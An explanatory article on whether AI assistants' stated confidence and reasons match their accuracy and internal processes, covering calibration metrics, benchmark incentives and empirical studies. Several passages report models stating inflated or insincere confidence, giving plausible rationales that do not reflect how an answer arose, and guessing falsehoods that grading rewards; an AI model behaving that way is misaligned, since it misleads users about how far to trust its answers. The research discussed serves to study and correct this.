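# Stated confidence and reasons in AI answers: what they can and cannot tell a user

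## What an AI answer, a confidence level and a reason each claim

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Their answers often include a statement of how sure the assistant is, as a number or in words such as "probably", and an explanation of why it gave the answer. Researchers study whether the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, whether the reasons match what produced the answers, and how both affect readers.

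In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take an allergy tablet with a blood-pressure tablet. The assistant answers yes, states that it is "85% confident", and gives the reason that the body breaks the two drugs down by different routes.

The "yes" is a claim about the drugs. A pharmacist could check it, and its truth doesn't depend on what happened inside the assistant.

The meaning of the 85% figure is less clear. It could report some internal estimate of the assistant's, or it could describe a track record, meaning that about 85 in every 100 answers with this label are right. Users also differ in how they read such numbers. If the figure describes a track record, a single outcome cannot refute it, because a bad reaction to the tablets might only mean that this answer was one of the other 15.

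The reason contains two claims. The first is about pharmacology: the drugs take different routes, and this makes the combination safe. The drugs may take different routes and still be unsafe together, since two drugs can also interact by adding to each other's effects. The second claim is about the assistant. Giving the reason in answer to "why?" implies that the assistant said "yes" because of the different routes.

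Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot asserts anything. The usual objection is that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs, and a language model may have neither decisions nor beliefs. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out this objection and resists it, arguing that calling the output "quasi-assertion" does not prove that it is an inhuman form of communication. The dispute makes little difference to the user with two tablets, because the words have the same content and suggest the same action either way.

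### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the question "Who directed Fight Club?" as an example. The software may pick "David" first and "Fincher" on the next run.

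The "85" in the medicine example comes out of the same lottery as the "yes". Another run might print 80 or 95.

A setting known as temperature controls how evenly the lottery spreads its chances. The model first computes a score x for each token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and have probabilities of 85% and 15% at T = 1. The same scores give "yes" 97% at T = 0.5 and about 70% at T = 2. So the probabilities in use depend partly on a dial that somebody outside the model has set.

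The scores come from training. In the first stage, the model predicts tokens in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the token that actually followed. The resulting base model continues a text roughly as its training sources would. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample dialogues, human ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable answers.

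In a base model, a high token probability marks a likely continuation of human writing, but after post-training it also reflects what raters and automatic graders rewarded. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), post-training can weaken the match between token probabilities and accuracy, and the confidence number a model states in its answer can then be the better guide.

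### Where a confidence figure can come from

Researchers have three common ways to get a confidence figure, such as 85%, from a model, but users usually see the figure from only one of them.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities directly. Keeling and Street give the example of asking a model whether the sentence "Fincher directed Fight Club" is true or false, and taking the probability of "True" as its confidence. This is harder with free-form answers because, as *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) pointed out, the probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, while the user cares about the claim. For example, a model may divide probability among "Yes", "That's fine" and "You can", although they all mean the same thing.

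Asking the same question many times avoids this problem. If the model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs, its confidence by this measure is about 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher is 40%. The researcher has to group the answers by meaning, which requires a second program when the answers are long. The result also depends on temperature, since a low enough setting would make almost any model look consistent.

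The remaining way is to ask the model how confident it is. This is stated confidence, and the "85% confident" in the medicine example is a case of it. It is more than a readout of the token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found by tracing how a model arrives at the number. (*Confidence over Time* (2026) counts a further family of methods, which estimate confidence from the model's internal states. Those need access that ordinary users don't have.)

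A model's stated confidence may not match the probability it gives its answer, and in the models where researchers can compare the two, they mostly don't match. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks. Each model rated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10, and the study compared these ratings with the probabilities the model had given to the options it chose. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The correlation is low partly because the ratings are bunched together. If a model rates nearly every answer 9 or 10, its ratings can't show which answers it was less sure of. These are not the strongest models in use, but outsiders can't make the same comparison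 for many commercial assistants because the providers don't expose the probabilities.

### Sincere, calibrated and informative confidence

A confidence report can be good in three ways that everyday language doesn't distinguish. It is sincere if it matches the model's internal estimate. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 85% of the answers labelled 85% are correct. It is informative if it gives right answers higher figures than wrong ones.

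Any one of these claims can be true without the other two. Three hypothetical assistants each answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 48 of the easy ones right (96%) and 37 of the hard ones (74%), for 85% overall.

| Assistant | Internal estimate (easy / hard) | Stated confidence (easy / hard) | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% / 74% | 85% / 85% | Calibrated |
| B | 96% / 74% | 99% / 95% | Informative |
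| C | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% | Sincere |

Assistant A's figure is accurate on average but doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Assistant B's figures are far too high, but a user who checked every answer below 99% would check the half that needs it. Assistant C reports its internal estimate exactly, but that estimate is poor.

Some real models come close to these cases. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small post-trained models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right. Their output resembles assistant C's, but their internal signals separate right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence does, so the report isn't sincere. Zhang and colleagues found something nearer to sincerity without accuracy in a task about humorous misspellings of names,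 where models did rather badly but their stated confidence followed their token probabilities unusually well. In the same study, post-trained models had a larger average gap between stated confidence and accuracy than their base versions, 0.29 against 0.19, even though their stated confidence correlated with their token probabilities no worse than the base models' did.

Researchers who want honest systems worry that a model could be calibrated without being sincere. Keeling and Street quote a 2022 warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could achieve calibration "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Such a model would give the confidence levels a careful expert would give, and they would match how often its answers were right, but they would not reflect anything the model had computed about its chances of being right. A user who only wants to know how far to trust the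 answer might not mind, but the numbers would mislead them on questions where the model is weaker than the expert it imitates.

Sincerity is also the hardest of the three to test. Under the usual definition, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls "faithful uncertainty", the words must match the model's internal state, whether or not they match the facts. This assumes that there is one internal state to match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three estimators of internal confidence to the same outputs of seven models and got three different results for how well the words matched. Keeling and Street go further and doubt whether current methods would track a model's degrees of belief even if it had any. I would therefore read any claim that a model's confidence is "sincere" as relative to the estimator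 used.

### Three kinds of reason, and what can be good about them

Text that explains an answer, a rationale, also comes from different places.

A reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. An LLM performs a limited amount of computation for each token. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that writing down intermediate results lets the model carry out longer calculations than it could in one step. Every token of the trace becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. However, a given trace may not have contributed to the answer in this way. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that form part of the computation from traces that merely rationalise a result the model would have reached anyway.

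*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that several providers hide the trace and show a reasoning summary instead, a shortened rewrite typically written by a cheaper, less capable model. The summary can be inaccurate even when the trace is a good record of the model's reasoning.

An after-the-fact explanation is a rationale the model writes once the answer is fixed. The sentence about different routes in the medicine example is one, because it comes after the "yes". The explanation may repeat reasoning from an earlier trace, or the model may have just written what usually follows such an answer. The user cannot tell which from reading it.

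As with confidence, three properties of a reason are easy to confuse. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation "plausible" if people find it convincing and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. Nwadike and colleagues add validity, which means that the steps are correct and support the conclusion. In the medicine example, a valid reason would be a sound justification for taking the tablets together.

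Suppose the two drugs do share a route, and the assistant said "yes" because the user phrased the question hopefully. Then the assistant's reason is plausible but neither faithful nor sound. If the assistant had written "I said yes because you seemed to want a yes", the reason would have been faithful, but hardly convincing and no justification for taking the tablets. A reason can also be sound without being plausible or faithful, as when the assistant gives a correct pharmacological argument that is too dense for the reader to follow, for a "yes" that the model recalled from a leaflet in its training text.

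How plausible an explanation seems also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept an explanation that a doctor would see is flawed. The people who most need an explanation can therefore be the least able to judge it.

Which property matters depends on what the user wants to do. A sound justification is enough for deciding about the tablets, and a pharmacist can check it without knowing anything about the model. Faithfulness matters for predicting the model's next answer, because if the hopeful phrasing produced this "yes", it will probably produce another when the drugs are dangerous together.

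### A human precedent

People, too, give reasons that may not match the causes of their choices. For *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) ran a supposed consumer survey in a shop, asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the right-most over the left-most by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied it had played a part when asked directly.

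Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such choices by naming a cause that seems plausible to them, without observing the process that produced the choice. On this account, their explanations can be correct, but only when the real cause also seems plausible.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) repeats an objection that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Shoppers tend to inspect a row from left to right. If they preferred each new pair of stockings whenever it was no worse than the last, they would choose the right-most of several identical pairs by judging quality. They would then be correct to say that they chose on quality, and position would have mattered only because it set the order of inspection.

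Later studies have also found that people can describe their own choices much more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies with homes, and at 0.57 with films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately. So participants had some access to how they made their choices that observers lacked, at least for deliberate choices of this kind.

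Studies that compare a language model with an onlooker have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two of them. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found signs that it used information another model could not get from that behaviour alone. Song and colleagues (2025) asked models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

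## What calibration guarantees and what it leaves out

Weather forecasters stated probabilities long before language models did, and the usual definition of calibration comes from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with forecasts of rain. A weak test of a forecaster is whether the average forecast matches the share of days on which it rained. Dawid's test is stricter: for every figure t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days with a forecast of t. For an assistant that attaches a confidence p to each answer, the condition is

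P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p that the assistant uses.

An assistant can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing, for example if it guesses at random on four-option questions and states 25% confidence in each answer.

### How researchers score confidence

No finite test can confirm the condition exactly. Out of ten answers labelled 70%, a calibrated assistant will quite often get five or nine right. Researchers therefore pool answers with similar figures into bins, such as 60–70%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

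ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers labelled exactly 100%. Because ECE hides the direction of the error, they also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test.

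*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model states 62% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 34 right (68%), then states 68% confidence in each of another 50 and gets 31 right (62%). In a single bin from 60% to 70%, confidence and accuracy both average 65%, so the ECE is zero. Bins half as wide give an ECE of 0.06 and show that the model was less accurate on the answers it was more confident in.

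The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. The proof takes two lines. If the true belief is q and the stated figure is p, the expected score is

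q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. With the plain gap |p − y| in place of the square, a model that estimates its chance of being right at 70% has an expected score of 0.42 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Lower scores are better, so this would reward exaggeration.

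The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts. Group the answers by stated figure, and let w_k be the share of answers in group k, p_k their stated confidence, a_k their accuracy, and a the accuracy over the whole test. Then

Brier = Σ_k w_k (p_k − a_k)² − Σ_k w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated model. The second measures discrimination, which is how far the stated figures separate groups of answers with different accuracy. It is subtracted because more separation improves the score. The last term depends only on how many answers are right.

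Two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right can both be perfectly calibrated but have different Brier scores. The one-level model gives a confidence of 70% every time. The two-level model gives 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and gives 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. The Brier score is reliability − resolution + uncertainty, which is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for the one-level model and 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17 for the two-level model.

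A user with time to check 50 answers will find 25 of the 30 errors with the two-level model by checking the answers labelled 50%. With the one-level model, the same user will find 15 on average.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of discrimination alone. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The one-level model produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the value for figures that don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For the two-level model, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher figure in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them, and 850 are ties, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 ≈ 0.74.

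AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so inflating them doesn't change AUROC if the order stays the same. The inflated model in the table is the two-level model with 90% raised to 99% and 50% raised to 80%.

| Model | Stated confidence (accuracy) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-level | 70% on all 100 (70%) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 15 on average |
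| Two-level | 90% on 50 (90%), 50% on 50 (50%) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 25 |
| Inflated | 99% on 50 (90%), 80% on 50 (50%) | 0.195 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 25 |

Half of the answers labelled 80% are wrong, so the inflated figures are a poor guide to whether to act on an answer without checking it. They are still a good guide to which answers to check.

Brier scores are also hard to compare between models of different accuracy. As a baseline, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use random guessing on four-option questions, with every answer labelled 25%. This scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is better (lower) than the 0.21 of the one-level model, even though that model gets 70% of its answers right. The guesser scores better because its results are slightly easier to predict, since 75% of its answers are wrong. A Brier score therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

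### Calibration belongs to a set of questions

Suppose the one-level model answered 50 history questions and 50 medical questions, and got 45 of the history questions and 25 of the medical ones right. It would still be perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but a user who asked only about medicine would see "70%" on answers that are right half the time. Michael and colleagues found that real models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones.

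The same happens when developers correct a model's figures using one set of questions and apply the correction to another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) recalibrated the probabilities that small open models gave to their own answers being true, using trivia questions with known answers from TriviaQA. Moon then applied the correction to questions from PopQA, sampled evenly from popular to obscure topics. On average, answers with a corrected figure above 75% were right less than 75% of the time. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the corrected figures were too low.

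It isn't clear which set of questions should be used to judge the confidence stated in a single answer. The question about the allergy tablet and the blood-pressure tablet is a medical question, a question about drug interactions, a yes-or-no question, and perhaps a question from somebody hoping for a yes. The assistant's accuracy may differ between these groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration does not solve it, because its definition assumes that the set of questions has already been chosen.

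One response is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make predictions fairer. As Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) describe it in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a model is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if its confidence figures are calibrated, within some tolerance, in every group. The groups may overlap, so the same answer could belong to both "medicine" and "questions in Spanish".

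Calibration within each group prevents miscalibration in history from offsetting miscalibration in medicine, but only for groups that someone has listed. Each group also needs enough questions with known answers, so more groups, or rarer ones, require more data. The groups cannot shrink indefinitely. If a group contains one question with a fixed answer, the only calibrated figures are 0% and 100%, and a model that could always choose correctly between them would not need a confidence level.

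### One figure for a long answer

Calibration also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, but many answers contain dozens of claims. If an assistant writes a short biography with 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For the whole biography to have a 95% chance of being true, each claim would need a chance of about 99.7%.

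How often a whole biography is correct depends on whether its errors occur together. Suppose each biography contains 20 claims, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true. If the assistant has either the right person or the wrong one in mind, the claims may all be true together or all false together, and the whole biography is correct 95% of the time. If the errors never coincide, every biography could contain exactly one, and none would be entirely correct. The expected number of false claims per biography is one in both cases.

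"95% confident" on a biography could mean that each claim is 95% likely to be true, or that the whole text is 95% likely to be free of errors. The two readings call for different amounts of checking. Kalai and colleagues count any response containing a falsehood as an error, but note that for open-ended requests it would be natural to consider the number of errors. Giving a figure for each claim avoids the ambiguity, but to work out a figure for the whole text, a reader would also need to know how errors in different claims depend on each other.

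### When the user knows something the assistant doesn't

Even for a single yes-or-no question, calibrated confidence can be inadequate when users combine it with their own knowledge. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this for a simple decision in which the user chooses whether to act, the outcome is yes or no, and the user does better when the choice matches the outcome. Before seeing the assistant's confidence figure, the user forms their own level of confidence, possibly from information the assistant lacks. In this setup, the assistant's figure is perfectly calibrated, and a yes outcome is at least as likely at higher levels of the user's confidence as at lower ones.

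The proof also assumes that the user decides monotonically, meaning that higher confidence from either the user or the AI, with everything else fixed, never makes the user less willing to act. Under these conditions, there are infinitely many situations in which every monotone way of deciding does worse than the best possible one, but the proof doesn't show that such situations are common.

This is the smallest example in their proof, with invented numbers and a story added. A buyer has test-driven a used car and has low, medium or high confidence that it is sound. The assistant has only read the advert and states 40%, 50% or 80% confidence. The table gives the share of cars that are sound for each combination of the buyer's and the assistant's confidence. The six combinations with a figure are equally common, and the others never occur.

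| Buyer's own confidence | Assistant states 40% | Assistant states 50% | Assistant states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The assistant is calibrated because each column averages to the percentage at its top. The buyer's impression is useful too, because 20%, 50% and 60% of cars are sound when the buyer's confidence is low, medium and high. But among cars for which the assistant states 50%, more than half are sound when the buyer's confidence is medium and fewer than half when it is high. Perhaps the sellers who write the adverts for these cars are good at hiding faults during a test drive.

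If buying a bad car and missing a good one are equally bad mistakes, the best policy is to buy wherever the table shows 80%, which gives the right decision 80% of the time. But under this policy, a buyer who hears "50%" must buy after a fair test drive and walk away after an excellent one. Suppose instead that a better test drive or a higher stated confidence never makes the buyer less willing to buy. That buyer can be right at most 70% of the time, compared with 60% when relying on the assistant alone or the test drive alone. In this example, the calibrated figure therefore helps the buyer, but not enough to match the best policy.

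The 50% is correct on average across all buyers who see it, but no individual buyer faces a 50% chance. This can happen even when the assistant's figure is the exact probability given everything it has been told, because the test drive reveals information that the advert lacks.

A sensible buyer who had seen the table would follow it, but people rarely have such a table. In the data that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez examined, people generally took a higher figure from the AI as a reason to be more confident, whatever they had thought before.

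Their remedy is a property called alignment, which requires that the chance of the outcome never fall when the user's or the model's confidence rises. If it never falls by more than α, some monotone policy comes close to the best one, losing at most 2.5α when a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A model can achieve alignment through multicalibration, with the user's confidence levels as the groups. In the car example, the assistant would first ask for the buyer's impression and then replace its figure with the share in the matching cell of the table, which is always 20% or 80%. Buying whenever the new figure is above 50% would then give the best result.

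The evidence that this helps real people is modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed predictions by 471 people who had AI advice on four tasks. People with advice did better than the AI alone only at recognising cities in photographs. That task had the best alignment, but the tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not be the reason.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a follow-up experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's perfectly calibrated confidence. When the first guess was poor, participants in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. However, the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also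 had different information. A cleaner comparison kept the cards the same and multicalibrated the AI's confidence, which reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved decisions by about 2 points.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An assistant can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading language models discourages this and helps explain why models "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods. They made the argument in the 2025 preprint and developed it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

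Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a base model cannot work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where the training text has no errors, the model's rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

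The theorem relies on the base model being calibrated in the probabilities it gives to whole texts, which follows from imitating the training text well. Stated confidence is calibrated separately, and it can be calibrated in a system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe such a system, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It is badly calibrated as an imitation of human text, but if it stated 100% confidence in each answer it gave, that confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

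Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance in the same way. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is that most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks surveyed in the preprint graded this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

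Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so they will tend to favour models that guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering pays when

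p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L / (1 + L).

With L = t/(1 − t), the right-hand side becomes t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which the *Nature* version corrects.) Kalai and colleagues also propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust to the stakes.

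This grading gives the one-level and two-level models different scores, even though they are equally accurate. At a threshold of 75%, the one-level model should abstain on every question and score 0, since answering everything would give 70 − 30 × 3 = −20. The two-level model should answer only the questions it labels 90%, which would give 45 − 5 × 3 = 30.

There is a close connection to the Brier score. Rescale the grading so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t. A model that acts on its stated confidence p answers at every threshold below p and abstains at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is

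∫₀ᵖ y dt + ∫ₚ¹ t dt = (1 + y)/2 − (p − y)²/2.

The first term depends only on whether the answer is right, and the second is half the answer's Brier score. So the Brier score measures how well a model decides whether to answer or abstain across all levels of stakes. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an equivalent formula as a training reward, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also trains models with a Brier term.

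### Objections to the argument

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also repeat common misconceptions from their training text, so not every wrong answer is a guess. If a model is 95% sure of a popular myth, even a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer gives it no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues accept that false training text causes errors, but their remedy applies only when the model has some usable doubt about its answer.

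Showing that a score rewards guessing does not show that it made today's models guess, and no one has measured how much of present-day hallucination comes from developers choosing models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested a narrower point by having four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.05 to 0.28. The choice of score can therefore decide whether a safeguard looks like an improvement.

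Stating the rule in the question may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. The four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but when run without the two-answer check, all four would have scored better at 75% and 90% by refusing every question. Moon found that small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, responded less to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told these models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

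Abstention rates that high have little room to rise, but the rates of four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, changed by at most 3.4 points. The models' behavior seems to have depended on the mention of abstaining and very little on the stakes. This is evidence against adding open rubrics to prompts as a quick fix. It doesn't show what would happen if developers selected and trained models for such scores over several generations.

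Ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, and the harm from an error varies with the question. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues concede this. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". Even an assistant that handles open rubrics perfectly would still have to judge the stakes in most conversations.

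Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports a last objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that an assistant which often admits it doesn't know could drive users away. If Xing is right, companies also have a commercial incentive to let assistants guess, and changing the benchmarks would remove only one of the incentives.

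## Tests of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to attach a confidence level to its answers to arithmetic problems, and the levels followed its accuracy fairly well. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' token probabilities for multiple-choice options were close to how often those options were right. Many researchers took the two papers to show that models have usable information about their own errors. In 2023, calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training but much less well afterward, which suggested that post-training had damaged its calibration.

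The GPT-4 plots used token probabilities, so they didn't show whether asking the model for its confidence would work better. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that asking often worked better for models post-trained on human ratings. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was usually too high, though less so in more capable models. Newer tests broadly agree with both. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually a little better calibrated than token probabilities. However, these models reasoned in writing first, which inflates the probability of any answer already named in the reasoning. The main change since 2023 is that many models are now "reasoning models", trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Their confidence figures behave differently from those of older models.

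### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues published their study in May 2026. They preregistered it, recording their planned analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick a favourable measure afterwards. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The other six, which they call chat models, were Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

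The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. The table shows both figures for each question set, averaged from the published results for the 11 models.

| Question set | Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading passages (SAT) | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
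| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Lifespan guesses (LifeEval) | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Judging given answers (HaluEval) | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |

On HaluEval, the models didn't answer the questions themselves. The researchers showed each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately false, so "accuracy" there is just the share of true ones. (Weighting the rows by their number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. These are lower than the headline figures, but the gap is still nine points.)

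The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. The simplest explanation is that difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. A model that states 80% confidence on every question is 20 points overconfident on a set where it gets 60% right and 15 points underconfident on a set where it gets 95% right, even if it has no general bias towards high figures.

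Michael and colleagues favour this explanation. If it is right, the nine-point average depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, and the same models could have come out underconfident with more reading passages and fewer false answers to judge. They think their harder items account for some of the overconfidence but not all of it, because a model can also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing.

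The models behind these averages also differed widely. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the two Gemini models got 95% to 97% right. The other seven got 29% to 45% right while stating 64% to 90% confidence, and they accounted for almost all of the overconfidence. This result is based on just 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

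OpenAI's o3 is the clearest exception to the general finding of overconfidence. Its stated confidence was 76% on the reading passages, where it got 98% right, and it was also underconfident on the science questions, the true-or-false questions and the logic puzzles. On HaluEval, its stated confidence was 54%, and 52% of the answers were true. Claude Sonnet 4's was 96% on the same answers. Lowering o3's figures to correct for overconfidence would have made most of them less accurate.

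### Guessing how long people live

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, because logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. Each question gives an American's sex and an age that person has reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, with narrower margins making the question harder.

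The correct probability comes from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. If a model guesses that a man who has reached 25 will die at 78, with a margin of five years, the researchers add up his chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83. This lets them check each confidence figure against its own correct value. On most tests an answer is only right or wrong, so a researcher needs many answers to judge the confidence figures.

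With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the chance was 92.0%. So the models were overconfident on the harder task and underconfident on the easier one (the hard-easy effect), even though only the margin changed.

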